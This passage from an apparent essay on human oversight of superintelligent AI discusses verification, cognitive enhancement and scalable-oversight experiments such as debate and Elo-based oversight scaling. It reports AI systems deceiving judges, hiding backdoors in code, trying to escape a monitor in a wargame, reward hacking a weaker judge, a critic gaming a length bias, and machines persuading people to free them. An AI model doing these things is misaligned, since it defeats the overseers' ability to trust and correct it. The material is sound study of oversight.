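The result probably holds despite this. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, though a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. So mathematicians may have good evidence that the theorem is true and still learn a faulty argument for it from the paper. Likewise, a certificate for the servant's plan wouldn't show that the readable explanation that came with it was correct.

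### Whether checking is easier in general

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that examples like Sudoku mislead people into thinking that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. He says this intuition comes from problems in the class NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. Many other problems aren't like this. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will ever stop.

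One reply is that the residents don't have to check every plan. They can reject any plan they can't check and ask for another, just as a customer could refuse a program if it wasn't clear that it would stop. A designer can also make checking easier by using only methods that the inspector understands. This is a good answer as long as the residents can check at least some of the acceptable plans and can tell when they can't check a plan.

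The second condition is harder to meet. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suggests that much of his disagreement with Christiano comes down to whether checking is generally easy, because delegation works much better if it is. He expects that if he closely studied one of the ordinary goods in his house, he would usually find it worse than it should be in ways he had never noticed. A buyer can easily confirm that a refrigerator is cold, but he may keep a badly designed one for years instead of returning it because he never thought about what else to check.

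Leike's AI critics might help with this, since a buyer who would never have thought of a fault can often recognize it once someone points it out. Wentworth's objection still applies to faults that the critics miss and to those whose importance the buyer can't see. The objection doesn't refute the view that checking can be much easier than producing, but it means the residents have to ask which parts of the plan are easy to check.

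### What the residents could check

The engineering parts look promising. The residents could require every town to have a working levee in every month of the forty years, and a computer could check the construction schedule against that rule. Someone would have to define "working levee" properly, and inspectors would have to confirm that the levees in the schedule match the ones on the ground. For the river forecasts, the residents could use a debate to test whether the servant had run its model correctly, and they could test the model itself against old flood records that the servant had never seen.

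The unnamed property of soils, prices and migration is more like the colour of the balls. The residents might hide the names of some villages, shuffle their records and ask the servant to pick out the same villages again. But it could recognize them from almost any other detail, just as a scratch could identify a ball. A better test would be to choose 20 pairs of similar villages and ask the servant which village in each pair will lose more people next year. If it were only guessing, with even odds for each pair, it would get all 20 right about once in a million tries. Getting them all right would be strong evidence that the servant knew something useful, provided it couldn't influence who moved. It would be much weaker evidence about what the property would do after the dams had changed the basin.

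The servant might also claim that no plan of similar benefit spares the valley. A rival system could try to refute this by finding such a plan, and the residents could compare the two plans by which farms they flood and how many floods they prevent. If the rival found nothing, the credibility of the claim would depend on how capable and independent the rival was.

Some questions have no result to check. A prover can't demonstrate whether fewer floods are worth the loss of a valley, and Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences and contested judgements from their guarantees. A promise that the plan will do nothing terrible is hard to check for a different reason. A test needs a definition of "terrible", and the residents can list only the harms they know about. A rival system could suggest others, but the residents would have to understand each one well enough to decide whether they minded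 it.

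## The view that people must enhance themselves to stay in charge

The remedies so far leave the residents with the minds they have now. They could instead try to become able to follow the plan through enhancement, which means changing a person's own mind to raise its speed, memory or reasoning. An AI adviser doesn't count, because it leaves its user's mind as it was. Some people think anyone who wants to direct a superintelligence for long will have to accept enhancement.

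### The argument in steps

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are in charge of a servant only if they can effectively authorize and correct what it does.
2. They can do that only if they understand its proposals well enough to judge them.
3. As the servant becomes more capable, people with unenhanced minds will lose that understanding.
4. So people who want to stay in charge permanently will have to enhance their minds.

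The premises imply that unenhanced people will lose control, but enhanced people might lose it too. To conclude that people must enhance themselves, a supporter has to add that some enhancement would restore the missing understanding, and that the residents can't keep the servant at a level they can follow.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 2, that being in charge requires understanding. Millum and Bromwich's account of consent conflicts with it on authorization, since the farmer can permit the flooding of her land without knowing why the plan requires it, but their account doesn't explain how she could correct the servant. People who would rely on experts and helpers accept that somebody must understand the plan, but deny that it has to be the person in charge. Those who think checking a plan is easier than producing one can reject premise 3 if being able to test a plan counts as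 understanding it, because unenhanced people may still be able to do that. Otherwise, they can reject premise 2 and say that testing is enough. People who think no one can direct what they don't understand accept all three premises, so they have to choose between enhancement, a weaker servant and giving up control.

The argument applies only to people who want to stay in charge. Someone could also accept all of it and not mind losing control. In a 2024 interview with Vitalik Buterin for 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin said he had enjoyed his childhood without understanding what his parents were doing, and could imagine adjusting to a similar life among superintelligent machines.

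### Buterin's version

Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, had set out his version in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He asked people which imagined future with superintelligent AI they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in comfort alongside superintelligent Minds. Buterin noticed that the Minds are completely in charge and that the human characters mostly carry out tasks for them. He thinks people in such a world would be little more than pets.

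Buterin considers *Star Trek*, where unenhanced crews give orders to their ships' computers, but doubts that such an arrangement would last, because the people giving orders would be far less intelligent than the machine and have less information, and because civilizations that let machines decide would outperform those that insisted on human control. The machines might also persuade people to release them. He asks his readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and guesses that with enough time they could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free.

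An aligned servant presumably wouldn't want to be set free, so competition matters more for the basin than the child does. If a neighbouring basin lets its servant act without waiting for approval, it may get better dams sooner, and the residents may feel they have to do the same. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, replies that chess is very competitive and computers play it far better than people, yet people still control it and no computer is about to take over the world championship. This shows that competition doesn't always take control away from people. But chess fans want to watch people play, whereas few farmers would accept more floods so that a human could design the levees.

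Buterin also considers having many competing superintelligences, so that none could dominate. He expects one to pull ahead, and thinks that even a stable balance would leave people as pets, so he proposes that people gradually merge with AI. The mildest form is an image editor in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture, instead of the artist typing one request and accepting the result. But Buterin expects that somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, unless a world government can stop every small group that tries. He doubts that people "using tools with their hands" could compete with it. The next step would be brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine and could shorten each exchange between them from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps would be biological changes to the brain and perhaps uploading,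 or running a person's mind on a computer.

Buterin also thinks this could make AI safer, because people who give feedback at each step of a decision have less incentive to leave the high-level planning to the AI. The basin's residents would help shape the plan while the servant formed it, instead of receiving four million finished pages. This would help only with the steps they could understand, which is why Buterin wants the people to change as well as the tools.

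In the interview, Buterin told Wiblin that if superintelligence is going to run the world, people who want to keep their agency should want it to be "human superintelligence". He added that he could be completely wrong about the path and that people should probably explore about ten paths at once. In his follow-up essay, published in translation as *Vitalik's new article* (2025), he argues that people should build AI as a tool for now, then use virtual reality and brain-computer interfaces to give it closer feedback, and only gradually arrive at a superintelligence that closely combines people and machines. MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration* reports that he prefers systems whose output people can edit along the way, and that he would like an interface that senses a person's emotional response while the AI is producing content.

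Buterin's other recent statements suggest that he now expects outside tools to do much of an overseer's work. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argues that a person facing a superintelligent persuader should have an AI analyzer on her side that is only slightly less intelligent. ForkLog reports his view that language models greatly scale human judgement and so ease the limits of human attention. Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026), however, discuss the danger that people will rely too much on automated systems and stop thinking for themselves, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*. These statements are consistent with the 2023 essay, since resisting manipulation is a smaller task than directing a superintelligence indefinitely.

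### Danaher's change of mind

Danaher defended a version of the enhancement view in 2013, before he wrote *The Threat of Algocracy*. He used "epistemic enhancement" for biomedical interventions meant to improve or add to people's capacities to gain knowledge, including moral knowledge. Drugs or implants might help citizens process more information, remember more facts and control distorting emotions. If everyone had access to these enhancements, they could help prevent an elite from taking over public decisions because it knew best.

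In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher still sees attractions in enhancement. People who can override an algorithm may bring back prejudices the algorithm would have avoided, and enhancement might reduce those prejudices while improving people's reasoning. But he no longer thinks it solves the problem of systems nobody can follow. He relies on the philosopher Nicholas Agar's distinction between modest enhancement, which takes people to the current extremes of human ability or slightly beyond, and radical enhancement, which gives them abilities no human has now. Modest enhancement might make every resident as able as the best hydrologist alive. The residents would then depend much less on hydrologists, but they still couldn't follow a plan that the best hydrologist can't follow.

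Danaher does see a use for modest enhancement combined with a law that allows only systems the ablest people can understand. Enhancement could then bring everyone else up to that level. He thinks some mix of human review and enhancement may be the most viable answer, but he isn't optimistic about it. Governments and companies might resist the limit because they would lose the benefits of the forbidden systems. The enhancements might not arrive in time, or only the rich might be able to afford them. People would also need a large education programme, because a memory implant wouldn't teach the farmer hydrology.

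### What each kind of change would do

Outside tools help most with authorization, since an AI adviser can tell the farmer what the plan would do to her. It can also evaluate the plan for her, but Danaher doubts that she would then understand it. Some philosophers hold that a person's mind can extend into the devices they use, so a folder of old emails might be part of their memory. On that view, the adviser's understanding of the plan might count as the farmer's. Danaher replies that someone who uses a calculator still doesn't consciously follow the calculation, and he thinks that taking part legitimately in public decisions requires conscious understanding. He also notes that data-mining tools tend to be most useful to those who control large collections of data, usually companies and governments.

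He also cites chess as a reason for doubt. When he wrote, teams of people and computers were playing the best chess, but the top teams weren't the ones whose human members understood the game best, because highly ranked players were too inclined to second-guess the computer. Teams did better by deferring to it more. The same might be true of the farmer and her adviser. The adviser could watch the construction day and night and tell her when to order a stop, but if following its advice usually worked better than using her own judgement, she would have less and less to contribute.

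A brain-computer interface would do little to help her vote on the forty-year plan, because communicating faster wouldn't make that decision much easier. It could help more with correction if the servant acted within seconds and somebody had to interrupt it. An interface that sensed her reactions might let the servant notice her unease before she could explain it, but she may feel no unease about a step whose importance she doesn't grasp. Receiving the adviser's conclusions faster wouldn't make her a better judge of them, though if the interface somehow let her hold forty thousand steps in mind at once, she might see why the eastern dam has to go before the western canal opens. Buterin acknowledges that such interfaces involve reading from and writing to people's minds. An interface that helped her stop the servant could therefore also give the servant a more direct way to influence whether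 she wanted to.

Biological enhancement would help with evaluation more directly, by improving her own memory or reasoning. Even modest gains might let her check the ordinary hydrology herself and judge better when a halt in construction would do more harm than good. Enhancement would matter less for authorization if Millum and Bromwich are right that she can already give valid consent. It could also be slow, since a genetic change that worked only in embryos would produce no adult overseers until about year twenty of the plan.

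A person who uploaded her mind might think much faster than a brain can, and might be able to copy or pause herself. She could read the whole plan before agreeing to it, keep up with the servant as it worked and have a dozen copies of herself look for mistakes, though the copies would share her blind spots. Danaher considers uploading highly speculative and mentions doubts about whether it makes sense. He also argues that preserving a person in artificial form might not by itself help her understand the algorithms. She might have to link her mind to those systems as well, as futurists like Ray Kurzweil hope people will, because uploading alone would mainly make her faster.

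### How far speed would go

Suppose the servant writes out every step of its justification, and the result is a billion lines long. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 317 years without a break, so nobody could finish it. A mind running a thousand times faster would finish in about 116 days. The residents could easily wait that long to decide on a forty-year plan.

A thousand ordinary readers could do the same, though. If each took a million lines, they would also need 116 days of reading, or just under a year at eight hours a day. The fast reader has the advantage of having read every line herself, so she might notice that line 12 contradicts line 900 million. But she would have to remember line 12, which by her own sense of time she read about 285 years earlier. Without a much better memory, she may be no more useful than a thousand readers working separately.

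She will also make mistakes. If she misreads one line in a million, she misreads a thousand in all, and if the argument needs every line to be right, any of those lines could contain a flaw that invalidates it. She could reread it all in another 116 days, but she may repeat some of her mistakes because they come from her habits of thought.

A trial in one tributary would still need several flood seasons to produce useful evidence, and each would feel a thousand times longer to her. If a neighbour took one minute to explain what he would miss about the valley, it would feel to her like almost 17 hours. An overseer who found her neighbours that slow might be tempted to predict their answers instead of asking.

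Thinking faster would give her much more time to work out the concepts she lacks, but that is enough only if she could grasp everything the servant does given enough time.

The servant might also think faster than she does. Buterin quotes a passage from *AI 2027* that imagines a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. An overseer thinking at a thousand times human speed would be slower than any one of them, and they could all keep writing while she read.

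### A servant that keeps improving

Enhancement might restore the residents' understanding only for a while. If the servant's ability doubled every year and theirs doubled every two years, the ratio between them would grow 32-fold in a decade. Buterin told Wiblin that if rival AI systems all grow exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if their growth rates rise, whichever is slightly ahead gets further ahead. The same could happen between a servant and its overseers.

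Wiblin doubted that merging would work, for two reasons. Dangerous AI might arrive in the next five or ten years, well before brain-computer interfaces could catch up. Even if they did, the human part might only slow the system down, just as building a machine around a bird wouldn't be the fastest way to fly from New York to London. Wiblin thought the competition that leads people to adopt AI would also lead them to remove the human from the hybrid.

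Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify without social context, whereas much of intelligence may have evolved for dealing with other people. He also said that developers train AI on text and video made by humans, so in a sense they are already building the aeroplane around the bird. These are reasons to think that human minds contain something an AI needs, but an AI might not still need a person after learning it. Buterin admitted that competition might eventually squeeze people out.

 

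Another reply, which doesn't depend on hybrids, is that overseers only need to understand the plans the servant submits. They don't have to match its intelligence or be part of it. An aligned servant could agree to submit only plans they can understand. This is Danaher's legal limit, except that it rises as the residents improve. The limit itself would keep the residents in charge, and enhancement would mean they had to give up fewer good plans. The limit would still be hard to maintain if other basins let their servants do whatever the servants judged best. Wiblin thought that a ban on AI without a human component would be similarly hard to achieve.

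### Who designs the enhancement

The servant would probably be the best designer of an enhancement. It might offer the farmer an implant with a justification she couldn't follow, which would leave her in the same position as with the dam. In one respect she would be worse off, because a bad implant, unlike a bad dam, might impair her ability to notice that it is bad. If she approved of the servant's plans afterwards, she couldn't easily tell whether she now understood them or the implant had made her more agreeable.

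The residents could reduce this risk by taking small steps. A few volunteers could accept a reversible implant that slightly improved memory, and their neighbours could test whether they remembered lists of words or found known mistakes in engineering drawings. People without the implant could watch for changes in the volunteers' character. If all went well, the volunteers could examine the next version more thoroughly than anyone could examine the first.

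This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that checking is easier than producing. If the neighbours can check an implant they don't understand, then premise 2 is too strong, and a supporter of enhancement has to explain why the neighbours couldn't check the servant's plans too. The supporter might answer that an implant has a narrow purpose, while the plan affects nearly everything in the basin. But memory tests wouldn't reveal a slow change in what the volunteers cared about. The residents would need to keep some people unenhanced for comparison, and a series of small changes could still add up to one that nobody would have accepted at the start.

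They could also insist that human engineers design the implants. Buterin would like the open-source movement, which publishes its designs for anyone to inspect and modify, to take a leading role in brain-computer interfaces. Nielsen fears that toolmakers would still control the people who use their tools. He could in principle modify his open-source browser, but in practice he has to use it as it is, and most people have even less of the necessary skill and time. A superintelligence might return some control by rewriting tools on request, but he expects this to help only somewhat, because specifying what one wants is itself a difficult skill, as any film director knows. The farmer could order an implant well only if she could specify what kind of judge she wanted to become.

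### People who decline

Some residents will refuse enhancement, perhaps for religious reasons or because they fear surgery. If the argument is right, they will lose their part in directing the servant while their enhanced neighbours keep theirs. Buterin accepts that enhancement may give powerful people more advantages over everyone else, but answers that superintelligent AI acting independently of people would be worse in this respect, and that a divide already exists between people who can use ChatGPT and people who can't. The comparison with ChatGPT isn't very reassuring, because people can stop using it whenever they like, whereas he lists irreversibility among the common worries about enhancement.

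Danaher's requirement that enhancement be available to everyone would help people who can't afford it, but not people who don't want it. It might increase the pressure on them, since others could say that their lack of influence was their own choice. If the farmer had to accept an implant to keep her say over her valley, her consent to it would hardly be voluntary.

The basin could instead give everyone the same rights. Estlund's point that superior knowledge gives no one a right to rule applies to enhanced neighbours as much as to experts, so the farmer could keep her vote and her right to refuse to have her land flooded. Her enhanced neighbours could only advise her. Unlike the servant, they would also have to live with the results of the plan. She would still depend on their goodwill, and some political philosophers would count that as a loss of freedom even if the neighbours never took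 advantage of her.

Supporters of the enhancement argument can't easily accept this solution. If a vote and good advisers are enough to keep the farmer in charge, she doesn't need to understand the plan herself, and premise 2 is false. If they aren't enough, people who decline enhancement lose control, and equal rights will only make the loss less visible.

### A few enhanced overseers

Early enhancements would probably be risky and expensive, so the basin might start by enhancing ten overseers to study the servant's plans on everyone's behalf. The other residents couldn't follow the overseers' reasoning and would have to trust it. They wanted to avoid relying on superior minds, but they would then rely on the overseers as well as the servant.

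They would still have gained something, because enhanced overseers might catch the servant's mistakes and one another's, as rival surgeons do. The overseers would also know from experience what losing a home is like, and the basin's courts could punish them for taking bribes. These advantages partly answer the main objection to relying on the servant as an expert.

The ten overseers' agreement, like that of any experts, would mean little if they weren't independent, for example if the servant had designed the same implant for all of them. The residents could use several kinds of enhancement from different makers and let people in the valley choose some of the overseers. They could also limit how long each overseer served. Term limits would work better if the enhancements were reversible, because otherwise the basin would have more and more retired overseers who could outthink everyone else.

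This arrangement might keep the servant under human control, but most residents would have no more control over it than voters have over a government. The farmer would have to choose between candidates who were much more intelligent than she was and might be very good at persuading her to vote for them.

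## What experiments show about weaker judges and stronger systems

Nobody can yet test whether the farmer would choose well between candidates far more intelligent than she is. Researchers can test smaller versions of her problem by asking a person or a weak AI system to judge a stronger system on questions whose answers the researchers already know. By repeating this with different systems, they can estimate how fast oversight fails as the gap between judge and system grows.

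### Measuring the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the system's rating is *H* and the overseer's is *G*, the overseer should win this proportion of their games:

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

At equal ratings, each side wins half the time. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven, and an overseer rated 800 points lower wins about one in a hundred.

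A model's general ability may help it more in one role than in another. Engels and colleagues therefore rated each of 14 language models separately as an overseer and as a system trying to defeat oversight. They compared both ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. An overseer whose general rating is 400 points lower doesn't have to lose ten games out of eleven. For example, a child who knows the right moves can always draw with a superintelligence at noughts and crosses. If some part of overseeing the basin plan were like that, the servant's extra ability would give it no advantage over the residents in that part.

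### Crossing the gap in stages

In nested oversight, people start with a weak AI system they trust and use it to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, they use the stronger one to oversee the next, and so on up to the system they want. Every stage has to succeed, because a bad system that gets through then oversees the next one. If each of ten stages has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 35%.

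Shorter stages are individually safer, but more of them have to succeed. Suppose an overseer beats a system of its own general rating ten times out of eleven, and each extra point of general rating adds one point both to a system's rating as an overseer and to its rating as the system being overseen. People want to oversee a system 800 points above their starting point. A single leap succeeds 9% of the time. Two stages of 400 points each succeed half the time, so both succeed 25% of the time. With four stages the chance of overall success rises to 33%, but with eight it falls to 27%. If the overseer wins only half its games against equals, a single leap is the best option, with a 1% chance of success.

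Engels and colleagues had the models play four games. For each game, they worked out the best number of stages and estimated the chance that every stage would succeed when the final system was 400 points above the first overseer.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers must identify a secret killer through discussion and votes | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
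| Debate | A judge must pick the right answer after two debaters argue | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a flaw hidden in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | Monitors improve, the AI hardly changes | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate barely beats guessing, even though it looks much better than the other games. A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas an overseer who played the other games at random would almost never win.

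All four figures are extrapolations. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points (1,103 to 1,377), so Engels and colleagues had to extend their fitted lines to reach 400. They also tested only single stages, and they prompted the models to deceive. A system that had learned to deceive in training might do it better. One encouraging result from the code game is that, although more capable models produced more hidden flaws that worked, reviewers found those flaws just as easily.

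If the residents replaced their servant with a stronger one every five years, and each replacement carried an independent 10% risk of permanently losing control, they would have about a 43% chance of still being in charge after eight replacements. This calculation doesn't depend on the table, which is not a forecast for any real servant.

### People who listen to one AI or two

Most experiments with human judges compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. Researchers usually assign it the wrong answer half the time. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters, and human judges often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate,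 but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate helped mainly when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, and that without this advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

People usually have opinions about a dispute already, so Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptics. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. They then questioned either two AI debaters or one AI consultant over three rounds and decided again. The debaters and consultants were all copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources.

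The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream views. Sceptics also did better with debate, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and a single consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge ended with the right answer in only 49.3% of them. Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, though still poor. Their Brier score, a measure of error in which lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25.

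### An adviser that is usually right

A useful servant would be right far more than half the time, which makes a different mistake likely. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions and a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. The participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it, and the other half talked to it without reading them first.

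Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, participants could check the model's answers online, and some also received the model's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment with a more optimistic result, in which people talking to an AI model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that some participants had succeeded by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy works well as long as people know things the model doesn't. The residents know how they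 feel about losing a fishery, but they would presumably have nothing to add on hydrology.

Simple deference also becomes hard to beat as the adviser improves. Suppose 990 of the servant's 1,000 proposals are good, and a reviewer catches eight of the ten bad ones but wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. She makes the right decision about 95% of the time, whereas someone who approved everything would be right 99% of the time. About six out of seven of her rejections are mistakes. But if one of the eight bad proposals she caught would have destroyed the basin, her review was worth those mistakes, so the residents can't judge an overseer by accuracy alone.

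### People and weaker AI systems on the same questions

Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of judge on ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets and mirror-image molecules. A judge might have to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded exploratory research into them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements. The human experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom began with the wrong general belief about the topic.

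People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The gain from debate is substantial, but 57.6% is still not far above a coin toss, and it is too low for the town council to rely on when deciding whether to flood a valley.

Combining votes helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve the results further. Confidence after the debate was also informative, since 74% of the judges who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right. The residents could count only confident votes, but they would then discard many votes, and a servant that knew the rule might find ways to make people confident.

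Weaker AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (which may have been chance), and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so a debate could add less information and was more likely to confuse them. Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold false beliefs, and those judges may have kept following the instructions.

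For this reason, the experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't show that people are generally better judges than AI systems. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds reached 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. But the Carro experiment does show that a method that helps people may not help the AI systems that replace them.

### Panels of copies

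If one AI judge is unreliable, the residents could ask several. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven judges, telling some judges to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. When the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When most of the copies started with the same false belief, a majority vote preserved it.

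Discussion sometimes made judges less accurate. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from different developers, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but requiring three copies of the same model to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

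This supports the warning that several copies of an adviser may be little better than one. But Carro and colleagues created the shared errors themselves, so their result shows how such errors affect a panel and gives little evidence of how often different models make the same mistake unprompted. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, including different ages and backgrounds to imitate, which may account for some of their advantage.

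### Debate as a training signal

Developers could also use debate to decide which answers to reward while they train a system. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate would give developers accurate labels. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic of equal strength then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the strong model defended its solution without a critic.

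The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. In one of those three pairs, the strong model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles and the judge only 12.5%. This is good evidence that a judge can evaluate some work it couldn't have produced, as people who think checking is easier than producing would expect.

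In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. They reviewed correct verdicts from one of the unsuccessful judges and found that it had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of them when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. It had started to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs, but people may well repeat a critic's opinion without testing it too. A resident who reads an eloquent objection to the plan could report it accurately to her neighbours without inspecting the dams herself.

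The successful judges ended up about as accurate as their critics, and further rounds of argument added nothing. So the residents might need only one good objection, but they would depend on the ability of whoever raised it. These critics were also free to agree with a correct solution, whereas a critic that gained from winning might invent faults.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and used debate to train a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, acted as judge and decided the reward. When the model was trained without a critic, it soon learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, the kind of reward hacking that Conitzer illustrated with anteater farms.

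Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to play both solver and critic. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy didn't collapse as training went on. Developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they may train past that point.

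The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. In early runs, its objections grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words or fewer, which sometimes left too little room to explain a valid point properly. They could see that the critic was exploiting the judge because they knew the right answers. If the servant's critic exploited a weakness in the residents' judgement, the residents might notice only that it had become very convincing.

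*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial debate demands too much of the judge, and proposes that the AI systems instead work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points the judge can check. That might suit residents who can read a river gauge but can't follow a long argument about one. It wouldn't help if both systems agreed on a wrong answer.

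### Why these tests can't settle the matter

Researchers often have a non-expert and an AI system work on a question that an expert can answer, then grade the result against the expert's answer. The AI system is stronger than the non-expert, but the expert can still tell when it is wrong. Nobody would be in that position with a superintelligence, so experiments have to test oversight methods using weaker systems or questions with known answers.

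The tasks have also been short. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study averaged about 11 minutes. Carro and colleagues used unfamiliar but simple questions, and wrote the statements themselves without expert verification. None of these judges had to keep track of forty thousand steps, and the right answer never depended on a concept that no human had. In the maths experiment, the judge and the trained model differed by less than ten percentage points in the share of problems they could solve.

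It is also unclear how the results would change with a much larger gap in ability. In experiments from 2024, debate could reduce an AI judge's accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. This suggests that debate works best with an intermediate gap. Carro and colleagues' human judges may be an exception, because they were probably the furthest behind the debaters and still improved. But they differed from the AI judges in many ways besides ability, and nobody has systematically varied the gap for people as Engels and colleagues did for models.

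These limits weaken both the negative and the positive results. A method may fail on small questions because of problems that stronger critics would fix, such as a failure to find the error. When a method succeeds, the reason may be that any judge could understand the relevant facts once somebody mentioned them. The residents can reasonably conclude that they should hear from two opposing advisers rather than one, but they can't tell from these results how much more capable than them those advisers can safely be.

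### When there is too much to understand

Bodkin and colleagues say they know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses scalable oversight methods like debate in production. But companies already have to deal with the volume of work AI produces. They quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff have no choice but to ask another copy of the company's GPT-6 Astra model to read what the first copy produced. He thought people had still been reading the code a model generation or so earlier.

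Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that output had increased while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code. They wrote far fewer still on code from automated accounts. Reviewers can understand a change without commenting on it, so comment rates measure attention better than understanding.

They propose testing understanding directly through comprehension audits. An independent auditor chooses a piece of research or engineering and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance, much as in a thesis defence. Between them, these people must deeply understand its design and behaviour and be familiar with its main findings. If they fail, they must stop developing it, and stop any release that depends on it, until they can explain it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release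 anything and have to withdraw earlier releases.

Auditors could examine a random sample of projects. If a tenth of a company's projects were ones nobody there understood, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. If the figure were one in a hundred, the same sample would include one only about 18% of the time, so audits are better at detecting a general decline in understanding than a single dangerous project. People might also prepare more carefully if they knew they might be audited. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly.

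An auditor in the basin could ask the engineers who approved the levee schedule to explain it, which would reveal whether they had skipped work they were able to understand. This test would be much less useful for the unnamed property of soils, prices and migration, because every engineer would fail it and the residents would have to abandon that part of the plan. Bodkin and colleagues face a similar problem with AI models, because nobody fully understands their inner workings. Their audits don't require people to explain those workings any better than the rest of the industry can. This is sensible for companies that want to continue working, but it makes the standard lowest for the parts of a model that people can't explain.

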